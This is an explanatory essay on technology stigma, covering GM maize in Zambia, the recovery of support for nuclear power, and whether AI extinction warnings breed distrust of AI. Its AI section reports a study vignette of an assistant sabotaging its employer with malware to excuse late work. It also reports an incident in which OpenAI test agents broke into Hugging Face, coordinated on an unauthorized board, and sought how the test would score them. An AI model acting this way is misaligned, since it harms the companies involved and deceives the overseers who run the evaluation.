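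Moral opposition does the most harm when the people who object are not the ones who go without. In 2002, drought left more than two million Zambians short of food, and the United States sent maize, some of it genetically modified. President Levy Mwanawasa refused it and called it poison. He stood by his decision after Zambian scientists toured laboratories in several countries and advised caution.

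The government had some ordinary reasons for refusing. Farmers might have planted the whole kernels, and the new genes could then have spread to local maize. Zambia also feared losing its food exports to Europe, where governments had stopped approving new GM crops. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg has argued that European attitudes did much to turn African governments against GM crops, which would mean that stigma among European shoppers influenced what hungry people in Africa were allowed to eat.

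Milling the maize would have prevented people from planting it, and Zimbabwe and Mozambique accepted GM maize on the condition that it was milled. Zambia refused even the flour, so its government must have had another worry, most likely that the maize was unsafe to eat. Americans had eaten GM maize for six years without any sign of harm, although they ate much less maize than Zambians, whose main food at nearly every meal is maize.

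The mass starvation that many people predicted did not follow, partly because the World Food Programme found other maize. No reliable count exists of the people who died or went hungry because of the refusal. Newspapers reported that villagers in one district broke into a store and took the GM maize, which suggests that at least some hungry Zambians did not share their president's objection.

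## What reversed the stigma on nuclear power

Support for nuclear power has risen in several countries since about 2020, although people who reject a technology whatever its benefits should be hard to win over. Governments that had planned to close their reactors have also changed course. Public opinion can therefore recover from a major accident, but the number of working reactors has hardly grown where opinion improved most.

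### Support in principle and support nearby

Gallup has asked Americans since 1994 whether they favour "the use of nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity". Support was 57% in 1994, 62% in 2010 and 44% in 2016 (Gallup, 2023). It was back to 61% by March 2025, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* Pew asks a more demanding question, about expanding the number of plants. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports a rise from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025. Starting in 2020 makes the trend look steeper than it is, because Pew had found 49% in favour in autumn 2019.

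Fewer people support a nuclear plant near their home than support nuclear power in general. Gallup (2026) found in March that 45% of Americans favoured building one "in your area" and 53% opposed it, compared with 34% and 63% in 2001. Local support has risen, but general support was 12 points higher than local support in 2001 and is about 16 points higher now. Radiation is probably not the only reason people object to a local plant, since 71% of Americans oppose a data centre nearby, according to The Decoder's *Americans would rather live next to a nuclear plant* (2026). In Britain, a YouGov poll in July 2026 found 47% in favour of nuclear power stations and 38% in favour of local ones, according to *Britons favour nuclear over solar and wind as future energy source* (2026), a press release from Eland Cables, which paid for the poll.

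Japanese opinion had further to recover. Three months after the Fukushima accident, 74% of Japanese voters wanted to phase out nuclear power, according to a poll by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun reprinted in the Asia-Pacific Journal (2011). In October 2016, the newspaper found 29% in favour of restarting idle reactors and 57% against, DW reported. Supporters of restarts first outnumbered opponents in the Asahi's annual survey in February 2023, by 51% to 42%, according to World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts*. Three years later, support was still 51% but opposition had fallen to 35%, according to a Russian news agency report in NAMPA's *Over Half of Japanese Support Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026).

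How pollsters treat undecided people makes a large difference to measured support for restarting nuclear plants. In December 2025, Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025) put support at 44.7%, while Asia Economy's *64.4% of Japanese Support Nuclear Plant Restart... Opposition Remains in Some Regions* reported 64.4% in another poll that month. But 29.2% of Jiji's respondents had no opinion or did not know. Among those who took a side, 63% wanted restarts, so the real difference between the two polls may be very small.

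Some of the highest support figures come from polls with easy-to-agree-with questions or sponsors that have a stake in the result. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) found that 81% of Americans think it important to use nuclear energy together with wind and solar to provide affordable electricity. Someone who favors wind, solar and low bills but not nuclear power might well agree. In Estonia, 71% support preparations for a nuclear plant, according to Estonian World's *Poll* (2026), but a company that promotes nuclear energy commissioned the survey. The recovery in support also varies by country. The Irish Times' *One in three Irish adults backs building nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that support rose from 28% to one in three in a year, with about 45% still opposed.

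### Governments change course

| Place | Earlier policy | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 2003 law to close all seven reactors by 2025 | March 2022: government decides to keep two open for ten more years. May 2025: parliament repeals the closure law |
| California | Plan to close the Diablo Canyon plant by 2025 | September 2022: legislature votes to let it run until 2030 |
| United States | Owners close Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor in 2019 and Michigan's Palisades plant in 2022 | September 2024: Three Mile Island's owner agrees to restart it for Microsoft. August 2025: regulators let Palisades return to operating status |
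| World Bank | One nuclear loan, to Italy in 1959, and later a ban | June 2025: board agrees to end the ban |
| Japan | 2014 plan to depend on reactors as little as possible | February 2025: new plan to make the most of existing reactors. July 2026: policy of replacing two to five by the 2040s |

The Belgian energy minister who arranged the extension in 2022 belonged to a Green party that had campaigned for decades to close the reactors. In Pennsylvania, the owner of the Three Mile Island reactor renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center, a name that includes neither "Three Mile Island" nor "nuclear". The company's announcement also gave the old name, so the change probably didn't mislead many people.

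Japan restarted its reactors one at a time. According to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026), the first restarts under the stricter safety rules came in 2015, and 15 reactors had restarted by January 2026, when Tokyo Electric Power, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, restarted one at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. Voters in the surrounding prefecture had elected a governor in 2016 who promised to keep that plant shut, but a later governor approved the restart in November 2025.

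The process reversed at the Hamaoka plant. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric Power had falsified data about how well the plant could withstand earthquakes, and regulators said in July that the company had tried to cover up evidence. On 14 September its president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors. A more favourable view of nuclear power in general does not give people a reason to trust Chubu after this.

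Other reversals failed in votes or came too late. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. In a referendum three months later, about 74% of voters favoured restarting it if regulators found it safe, but turnout was too low for the result to count. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, when a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% of Germans thought this was wrong. Australia's opposition promised to build reactors and lost the May 2025 election badly, though mostly over other issues. According to World Nuclear News' *Cross-party interest in Australian nuclear future, poll suggests* (2026), a poll for a pro-nuclear group has since found that almost two-thirds of Australians think the country should consider nuclear power, though they may not support building it.

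### Reluctant acceptance

Nick Pidgeon, the psychologist who studied people living near reactors, uses "reluctant acceptance" for the common attitude of disliking nuclear power but putting up with it because climate change or power shortages seem worse. In the National Academies workshop report, he traces this attitude to the early 2000s, when supporters in Britain and the United States began to present reactors as a way to cut emissions and secure energy supplies. Acceptance slowly rose, but people interviewed still doubted that the experts understood the risks. In focus groups on small reactors, participants often said that if the reactors were so safe, the government should put one near the White House.

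Someone who thinks this way can go from supporting nuclear power to opposing it without changing their view of how safe reactors are. They might accept a new plant when the alternative is burning imported gas, then oppose it when batteries get cheap enough to replace the gas. Pidgeon adds that many people dislike being asked for a yes or no on nuclear power and want to compare it with other ways of cutting emissions. In Pew's 2025 survey, more Americans wanted to expand solar power (77%) and wind power (68%) than nuclear power.

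Japanese polls also suggest that opponents have become less certain rather than enthusiastic. In the Asahi's polls, opposition has fallen since 2023 but support has not risen. In a separate survey, about a third of people said they did not know how Japan should use nuclear power in future, the highest share since the survey began in 2006 (Nagata, 2026, *Report on the Results of the Public Opinion Survey on Nuclear Energy*).

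Reluctant acceptance is still a real change, because a person who dislikes reactors but accepts them after comparing them with coal is no longer simply shunning them. Fewer people may now be strongly opposed, too, but polls differ on how many remain. Bisconti Research's *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2025) found 6% of Americans strongly opposed, while Gallup found 15% that year with almost the same question. Gallup's figure is probably the better guide, because Gallup telephones people at random, whereas Bisconti, the nuclear industry's pollster, now uses an online panel.

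### What changed people's minds

The energy shock that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 fits the timing of the shift in Japanese opinion well. In polls by the business newspaper Nikkei, support for restarting reactors "if safety can be ensured" rose from 44% in September 2021 to 53% in March 2022 (The Japan Times, 2022), while power prices surged and the government warned of electricity shortages in Tokyo. But Japanese electricity prices had also risen steeply by 2014, and support for restarts stayed at only about 30% in the Asahi Shimbun's annual survey, which began in 2013. High prices were apparently not enough to change people's minds while the accident was recent.

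American opinion fits the price explanation less well. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Nuclear Energy Highest in a Decade* notes that support has tended to rise and fall with the price of oil. Yet in March 2022, when petrol prices were soaring, support was only two points higher than in 2019. It rose ten points over the next three years, while the share of Americans who worried a great deal about the cost and availability of energy fell from 47% to 35%.

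The time since the last major accident does not explain the American pattern either. Gallup found 57% in favour of nuclear power in a poll finished five days before the tsunami hit Fukushima in 2011, and 57% again a year later. Other polls showed a sharp drop just after the accident, so Gallup may have missed a brief shock, but support in Gallup's polls was lowest in 2016, after five years without another meltdown. In Japan, time probably mattered more. Support there did not rise a little each year, as it would have if steadily fading fear had raised it directly, but fading fear could have made people readier to change their minds when the next energy crisis came.

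Climate change is the reason supporters most often give. In Pew's survey, 40% of Americans who wanted more reactors said it was because nuclear power is clean or low in carbon. But people may support it for reasons other than the ones they give, and support has not always risen with concern about climate change. In Ireland that concern fell slightly over the same year in which support for reactors rose. Pidgeon cites a survey of four European countries in which people more worried about the climate thought less of nuclear power. That may only reflect the long opposition of environmental groups, some of whose members have since changed their minds, so it does not rule out climate concern as a cause. In the United States, Republicans have moved towards nuclear power about as much as Democrats since 2020 while turning against wind and solar, so worry about emissions seems unlikely to explain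 their shift.

Electricity demand from AI came too late to start the change in opinion. Japanese support for restarts had passed 50% before ChatGPT existed, and Pew Research Center (2025) shows that 56% of Americans already wanted more nuclear plants in May 2024, four months before Microsoft's deal at Three Mile Island. AI has had a clearer effect on governments and companies. Japan's government cited the power needs of new data centres in its 2025 energy plan, and Microsoft's 20-year contract gave the reactor's owner a reason to repair it.

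Political leaders may have helped, but the evidence is mixed. Riffkin points out in *U.S. Support for Nuclear Energy at 51%* that Gallup's record of 62% came soon after President Obama, a Democrat, promised loan guarantees for two new reactors. Presidents of both parties have since backed nuclear power, and the partisan gap is smaller than on other kinds of energy. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) found 54% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats in favour of government encouragement, up from 42% and 32% in 2022. In Japan, the Nikkei majority for restarts came before Prime Minister Fumio Kishida proposed new reactors on 24 August 2022. Jeong reports in *Japanese Government's 'Consideration of New and Expanded Nuclear Power Plants'* that within days of his speech, 58% of voters told the Asahi they opposed building new plants or expanding old ones.

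Support has also risen too fast for a new generation to explain it. About 4 million Americans turn 18 each year, in an adult population of roughly 260 million. Even if all of them supported nuclear power and each replaced an opponent who had died, support would rise by only about eight points in five years, half the rise Pew found. Young Americans are also not especially keen on nuclear power. Pew found that 61% of Republicans under 30 favoured it, compared with 75% of those over 65. But Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that 50% of adults under 35 favoured a local plant, compared with 39% of those aged 55 or over. People who don't remember Chernobyl may dread reactors less without being any more convinced that the country needs them.

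No single cause explains the reversal in both Japan and the United States. In Japan, a supply crisis seems to have changed people's minds, after the passage of time had made them more open to change. In the United States, support kept rising after the crisis eased. Agreement between the political parties may have sustained that rise, though nobody has tested this properly.

### Few new reactors

Reactor building in the United States did not pick up much as public fear subsided, which suggests that fear was not the main obstacle. Between 2007 and 2009, as support approached its 2010 peak, American companies applied for permission to build more than two dozen reactors. They finished two, both at Vogtle in Georgia. Cheap shale gas and slow growth in electricity demand ended most of the other projects, and the owners of two half-built reactors in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017 after they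 went over budget.

The recent rise in support has not yet led to many new American reactors either. In the decade to 2025, eight closed and three opened. Reactors take so long to plan and build that opinion in 2025 cannot have affected how many are running now, but it could have affected how many companies have begun. According to the International Energy Agency, 48 of the 52 reactors begun elsewhere between 2017 and 2024 used Chinese or Russian designs. Most had generous state finance, which seems to matter more than public opinion.

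American companies have been quicker to revive old reactors than to build new ones. The owner of the Three Mile Island reactor expected to spend about $1.6 billion to restart 835 megawatts, or around $1,900 per kilowatt. The two new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, cost about $35 billion for 2,200 megawatts, or roughly $16,000 per kilowatt. The public is no more frightened of a new reactor in Georgia than of Three Mile Island, so the difference in cost explains the companies' choices better than public fear does. Even restarts are difficult, and Palisades missed its owner's target of running again by the end of 2025.

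Cost therefore looks like the stronger barrier to new American reactors today. ecoAmerica finds that worries about health, safety and waste have eased since 2018, while cost remains a primary concern. Fear may still be partly to blame, because any costly rules it produced decades ago do not disappear when opinion improves. Hess (2026) says in *The nuclear lobby getting cold feet about public acceptance?* that people in the industry still disagree about whether economics or public acceptance is the greater problem, and that nuclear power's share of the world's electricity is still falling.

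Japan is different because its utilities have already paid for the reactors. Which ones run depends on safety reviews and local consent. Japan Today's *Japan FY2025 nuclear output highest since 2011 crisis at 34% of capacity* reports that 15 of the country's 33 operable reactors were in use, and that no other plant had both passed its safety review and won local consent. A national majority in favor of restarts cannot overrule a regulator or governor who has doubts, which is understandable after Hamaoka.

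### GM labels and gene-edited crops

Producers of GM food long resisted compulsory labels because they expected shoppers to read them as warnings. In July 2016 Vermont became the only American state to require labels on GM food. In 2018 the economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk tested the producers' expectation by comparing how attitudes changed in Vermont with how they changed in the rest of the country, so that a nationwide shift would not look like an effect of the labels. They estimated that the labels reduced opposition to GM food by 19%.

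Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels give shoppers a sense of control, which fits the research on dread and the focus groups' dislike of "cold pasteurization". But Vermont is one small and unusual state, and Congress overrode its law within weeks, although some companies had already changed their packaging. Something else that happened in Vermont that year could also explain the result. The study is good evidence that labels need not increase opposition, but weaker evidence that they would reduce it by a fifth elsewhere.

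The European Union is trying almost the opposite approach with crops that scientists have gene-edited, making small changes to the plant's own DNA. In 2018 its highest court ruled that these crops fall under the strict law on genetically modified organisms. In December 2025, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to treat many of them much like ordinary crops, as long as conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. Crops edited to tolerate weedkillers will not qualify. For those that do, bags of seed will need a label, but food in shops will not. The deal allows two years of preparation after the law takes effect, so the new rules cannot apply before 2028.

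These rules will remove some useful crops from a stigmatized category, but the category itself will remain stigmatized. Golden Rice would not benefit from the rules because it contains genes from maize and a bacterium. Shoppers may also feel deceived if campaigners later tell them that their tomatoes were gene-edited, a risk that Vermont's labels avoided.

### How long it took and what stayed lost

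A majority of Japanese people came to support restarting reactors about 11 years after Fukushima, and American support for nuclear power in Gallup's polls took 15 years to return to within a point of its 2010 record. Neither public had to become more favorable to nuclear weapons first. In a survey in the summer of 2026, 76% of Japanese people wanted to keep the country's rule against making, possessing or hosting nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *76% in Japan support upholding 3 non-nuclear principles*. People can evidently become more willing to use reactors while keeping a strong taboo on weapons, whatever first connected the two in their minds.

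People changed their minds about nuclear power when they needed electricity and the alternatives looked worse. Those conditions are hard to create, and GM food has had no equivalent, since most shoppers can buy something else. Labels and honest disclosure are easier to introduce, but there is still little evidence that they can reverse a stigma.

Some of the losses were permanent. Five of Belgium's seven reactors had closed by the end of 2025. Two of those closed after parliament had repealed the law requiring it, because their owner no longer wanted to run them. Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident, and its utilities have written off more than a third of them. The owners of Germany's reactors are dismantling them and say they have no interest in restarting. The United States kept most of its reactors but lost many of the people who knew how to build them. The crews at Vogtle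 had to relearn much of the work, and electricity customers paid for it.

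## Whether extinction warnings breed distrust of all AI

Nuclear power took more than a decade to regain the support it lost, so people who fear a similar stigma on AI want to know early whether extinction warnings are creating one. A direct test would give some people such a warning and measure whether they were more likely than others to turn down a useful AI program, such as one that reads mammograms. Nobody seems to have published that experiment. The closest studies measure how extinction warnings change people's estimates of risk, or how other bad news about AI changes their trust in it.

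### Headlines and a public talk

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test, three online experiments run in early 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The experiments tested a common criticism of extinction warnings, that they distract the public from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. One group read five news headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content but not in writing quality.

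The headlines warning of AI catastrophe made people more worried about one, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which stayed higher than concern about extinction throughout.

Headlines about extinction could instead make people think worse of ordinary AI too. The first experiment found a small effect of this kind: people who had read about extinction rated AI's capability to cause immediate harms 0.18 points higher than the control group did. In the third experiment the difference was 0.12 points, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the 69 hypotheses they had registered. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would look significant by chance. This is weak evidence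 of spillover, and believing that AI can spread misinformation is very different from refusing to use it.

Hoes and Gilardi list 19 outcomes, but none is trust in AI or willingness to use it. In their second experiment, they also asked about feelings toward AI and support for AI policies, which are closer to stigma. They do not discuss the answers in the article, but the data are public, so another researcher could check whether the doom headlines made people like AI less.

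In March 2026 Nate Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard, then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on the 89 people, out of about 180 present, whose answers before and after the event could be matched. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one range among the seven people could choose from. Newcomers' estimates shifted most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

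The study had no control group, and the speaker helped write it. After listening to him for an hour, people may also have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The audience's views were unusual even before the talk, since AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. More importantly for stigma, the survey asked only about the size of the risk, how confident people were and whether the risk should be a global priority. People who thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone might still have been willing to use a chatbot.

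Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to mobilize the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilize them in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most. If so, a broad backlash against AI is more likely to start with lost jobs than with superintelligence. But a message that fails to make people act might still leave them uneasy, and unease is enough to create stigma when people can buy an alternative.

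### Warnings about ordinary mistakes

Some experiments from 2026 measure trust after a warning, but the warnings are about everyday errors. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) divided 500 American adults into five groups. One group saw only the usual small notice that AI can make mistakes. The others read cards about specific risks, each with an example of a chatbot answering a health question poorly. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations and answered questions about trust.

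People who read the cards scored 2.73 out of 5 for trust in chatbots on health, compared with 3.13 for those who saw only the notice. The gap is 0.45 standard deviations, which means about two-thirds of the notice-only group trusted chatbots more than the typical person who read the cards. The trust score included willingness to rely on a chatbot's advice and to share personal details with it, so it is the closest of these measures to actual use.

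The loss of trust was uneven, though. The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions and for advice on living with an impairment. They made no significant difference for emotional companionship or healthy living. Cards about risks specific to health also lowered trust more than cards about AI's risks in general. These people were not shunning chatbots indiscriminately. They became warier mostly where a wrong answer could hurt them, which is what a good warning should achieve. (All five uses involved the same kind of chatbot, so the study cannot show whether the warnings would have put anyone off a mammogram program.)

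*Safety Nudges* (2026) put warnings inside people's own chatbot conversations. Participants came to think the answers were less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots fell by only 0.07 points, which could easily be chance. They seem to have checked individual answers more carefully without changing their general opinion, though some may have understood the trust question differently the second time.

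There is less evidence on support for funding. In one online experiment about AI and energy use, negative messages reduced support for government subsidies for AI-enabled technology and increased support for regulation. This could mean less funding for something that may be useful, but people who have just read that a technology wastes electricity have an ordinary reason not to subsidize it.

### When one AI misbehaves

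Stories of an AI's misconduct breed distrust of other AI systems more readily than these warnings do. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) had some American participants read about an office assistant that deliberately installed malicious software on its employer's computers so that the damage would excuse its late work. Its colleagues fell behind and got into trouble. Others read about an assistant that installed ordinary software and did its job. Each story had an AI version and a human version.

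In the first experiment, 720 people rated how likely chatbot assistants in general were to do various bad things, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.93 among people who had read about the bad chatbot and 2.74 among those who had read about the ordinary one. Reading about a bad human assistant had a similar effect on ratings of human assistants in general. In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 people answered questions about all AIs or all humans.

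| Rated group in the second experiment | After reading about misconduct | After reading about ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| All AIs, if Ezal was an AI | 3.61 | 2.51 |
| All humans, if Ezal was human | 4.15 | 4.05 |

People blamed AIs in general for what one AI, Ezal, had done, but they did not blame humans in general for what one bad employee had done. After reading about Ezal, people expected more bad behavior from all AIs, and this rise was about 40% as large as the rise for Ezal itself. Even so, they rated AIs as less likely to behave badly than people who had read about the employee rated humans.

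Some of this generalizing is sensible. People have met thousands of other people, so they learn little about humanity from one more saboteur. They know far fewer AI systems, so each one is stronger evidence about the rest. Unlike two office workers, copies of the same AI model also share the same faults. But it would be a mistake to extend the judgment to a program built differently for another purpose. Manoli and colleagues asked only about chatbots or "AIs, in general", so their participants could not make an exception for medical software. The experiments also measured moral judgments, not trust or use, and the researchers excluded nearly a fifth of the people they recruited, mostly for giving incomplete answers or failing comprehension checks on the story.

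There is some evidence that such judgments affect use. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an earlier study of a "one bad apple" effect, in which people who had worked with a poorly performing algorithm became less willing to use other, unrelated ones. This is at least close to spillover in behaviour, but it came from a bad experience rather than a warning.

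However, people do not always blame the AI for a failure. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants judged experts who had worked with AI support. When the expert failed, trust in the expert fell, but trust in the AI did not fall significantly. The study did not test whether the two changes differed, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks. The result still suggests that people might not blame a hospital's AI for a wrong diagnosis if a doctor had signed it.

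### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks when, between 11 and 13 July 2026, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack resembled Ezal's sabotage but was much larger. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test would score the agents.

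The incident makes warnings about loss of control more believable, as campaigners quickly noticed, so distrust caused by the attack may be mistaken for distrust caused by the warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August that tested messages about AI risk on conservative and liberal men and women. The messages that worked best with all of them began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then turned to the Hugging Face incident, and ended with possible catastrophes.

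If campaigns follow that script, researchers will find it very hard to tell afterwards which part people reacted to. The script also links extinction to products people already use, and a narrow taboo on superintelligence would have to avoid that link. But the focus groups tested support for safety rules, which people can want while still using AI.

### A jump in 2023, then little change

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults in late June how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. The table gives its results since 2021.

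| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the change came between 2022 and 2023. The open letter calling for a six-month pause and the statement on extinction risk both appeared in 2023, so the warnings may have made people worried, but the timing fits other explanations equally well. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and many people were discovering for the first time that a machine could write a school essay or do part of their job.

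The next three years are harder to reconcile with the idea that warnings have a large effect. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025, and tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence, yet the share of people who were mainly concerned stayed within two points of its 2023 level. The survey's margin of error is 1.8 points, so even those changes may be noise. The question could still miss stronger concern, because someone who was mildly concerned in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. Concern among young adults has also continued to rise.

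The latest survey ended on 28 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so it cannot show how the attack affected public opinion. Next year's survey may show a rise, but by then people will have had many other reasons to change their minds.

Widespread concern about AI has not led to widespread avoidance of it. About a quarter of American adults used chatbots daily in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center. The Next Web (2026) reports from Pew's figures that, by one measure, the share of workers using AI in their jobs rose from 16% in 2024 to 21%. About half of adults did not use chatbots at all, but 60% of those said they were simply not interested. Some use is hardly voluntary, though, because employees may have to use whatever software their company buys.

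### Data centres and the November votes

Public resistance to AI has been strongest against data centres. In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. By comparison, 53% opposed a nuclear plant. Gallup worded the two questions alike, but it had never asked about data centres before, so there is no trend to compare with its polls on nuclear power.

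The reasons people gave for opposing data centres do not support the conclusion that AI has become more stigmatized than nuclear power. In a follow-up survey in April, Gallup asked opponents to explain why in their own words. Half mentioned the resources that data centres use, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned traffic, crowding or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI itself.

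Jobs came up mainly among people who wanted a local data centre, 55% of whom said that it would bring work. A person can therefore worry that AI will take office jobs and still welcome the construction jobs that a data centre brings.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41, and in 40 of them voters favoured new limits or requirements. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) cites a Ballotpedia count of 47 measures decided during the year, 46 of them for limits. The exception in both counts was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected extra reviews for large industrial projects.

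About half of the measures were in Ohio, where the margins were large. Perry approved restrictions with 87% of the vote and Sunbury banned large facilities with 79%, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that Piqua banned data centres and removed three city commissioners who had approved one for Meta.

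These towns were not a random sample of the country. Citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and people mostly organize against a project when somebody proposes one nearby. In a statewide poll a month earlier, 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities, FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports. That majority is much smaller than in Perry or Sunbury. National opposition was 75% in an August survey cited in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), compared with 71% in Gallup's March poll. The four-point difference is very weak evidence that the attack on Hugging Face hardened opinion, because different organizations ran the two surveys.

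The details of the measures are also evidence against a general aversion to AI. Many apply only to facilities that draw more than 25 megawatts, which would exempt an ordinary hospital's server room, and some last only 180 days. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Voters who thought AI itself was tainted would have little reason to care how much water it used. Angela Huffman, who led the opposition to a project in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told reporters that she did not oppose AI or development in general. She objected to tax breaks for developers and to how little say residents had.

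### Separating the causes

Extinction warnings are only one possible source of distrust, and the others lead to different predictions about who will distrust AI and what would reassure them.

If extinction warnings were the main cause of distrust of AI, distrust should be greatest among people who have heard and believe them, regardless of what has happened to their own jobs or bills. Promises of cheaper electricity would do little to reduce it. There is little evidence for this explanation. Headlines about extinction make people more afraid of extinction, but no experiment has shown that they turn people against a useful product, and Pew's figures have hardly changed during three years of further warnings.

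Distrust caused by an incident should depend on what went wrong and who was responsible. Customers who stop using another company's unrelated translation program after the attack on Hugging Face are generalizing the way participants did in the experiments on misconduct. Researchers have good laboratory results on this kind of spillover but no reliable measurement of it after a real incident.

Economic grievance is the explanation with the best support outside the laboratory. Door-to-door campaigners in northern Florida and reporters interviewing Ohio voters repeatedly heard about electricity bills. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The question combined AI and data centres, so some of those voters may have been thinking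 of chatbots and others of their electricity bills. This grievance should ease if developers pay for their own power supply, and a few towns could test this by negotiating such terms.

Dislike of the companies is harder to isolate because it overlaps with the other sources of distrust. Barry Blankenship, who led a campaign in Trenton, Ohio, told WVXU that the result showed "we can beat big tech". Ohio residents also complained that officials kept projects secret. If the companies are the problem, people should be more willing to accept the same software from a university hospital than from a technology firm.

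### Judging AI's use and its rules

People can support AI regulation without distrusting all AI, so polls that show growing support for regulation do not by themselves show stigma. Similarly, a person who flies every week may want strict aircraft inspections, and may fly so often partly because the inspections exist.

People seem to think differently about using AI and governing it. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 3,524 American adults about AI in general and six applications, including medical diagnosis, policing and weapons. Those who expected larger benefits were more supportive of using AI, but the expected benefits did not drive their views on governing it. A group of 425 students on a computer science master's course, most of whom had worked in technical fields, were more supportive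 of using AI than the public but no more supportive of regulating it.

The survey dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and its statistical model assumes that expected benefits lead to support and not the reverse. Research on the affect heuristic gives a reason to doubt this, because people who already like a technology tend to see more benefits in it. The distinction between use and governance still helps in interpreting later polls. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) similarly finds that support for legal rules depends heavily on whether people think existing policy is adequate. Someone who reads about Hugging Face and decides the rules are too weak has not necessarily stigmatized AI.

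### An experiment that would settle it

A better experiment would compare all these causes at once and offer people real choices. Researchers could recruit adults from the general public and randomly assign each to read one of seven texts of similar length.

| Text | What comparing it with the neutral text would show |
|---|---|
| A warning about superintelligence that says medical AI should continue | Whether fear spreads despite careful wording |
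| The same warning, but about "AI" | Whether loose wording makes it spread further |
| A factual report of the attack on Hugging Face | The effect of an incident |
| A report on electricity bills and lost jobs | The effect of economic grievance |
| A report of an AI company hiding its lobbying | The effect of disliking the companies |
| A warning about a deadly pandemic | The effect of alarming news in general |
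| A neutral article about gardening | (Baseline) |

Participants would then choose whether a doctor alone or a doctor with an AI program should check a photograph of a mole, and they would receive the actual result. They could also donate part of their payment to a charity that uses AI to find security flaws in hospital computers, or to a similar charity that does the work without AI. Real stakes matter because people lose nothing by telling a survey that they would never use AI. The researchers could add hypothetical questions about a wider range of products, as *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) did when it asked people to rate the risk of ten AI applications and their own willingness to adopt them. Asking about trust in AI before and after the text, as *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) did with a general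 warning, would make small changes easier to detect.

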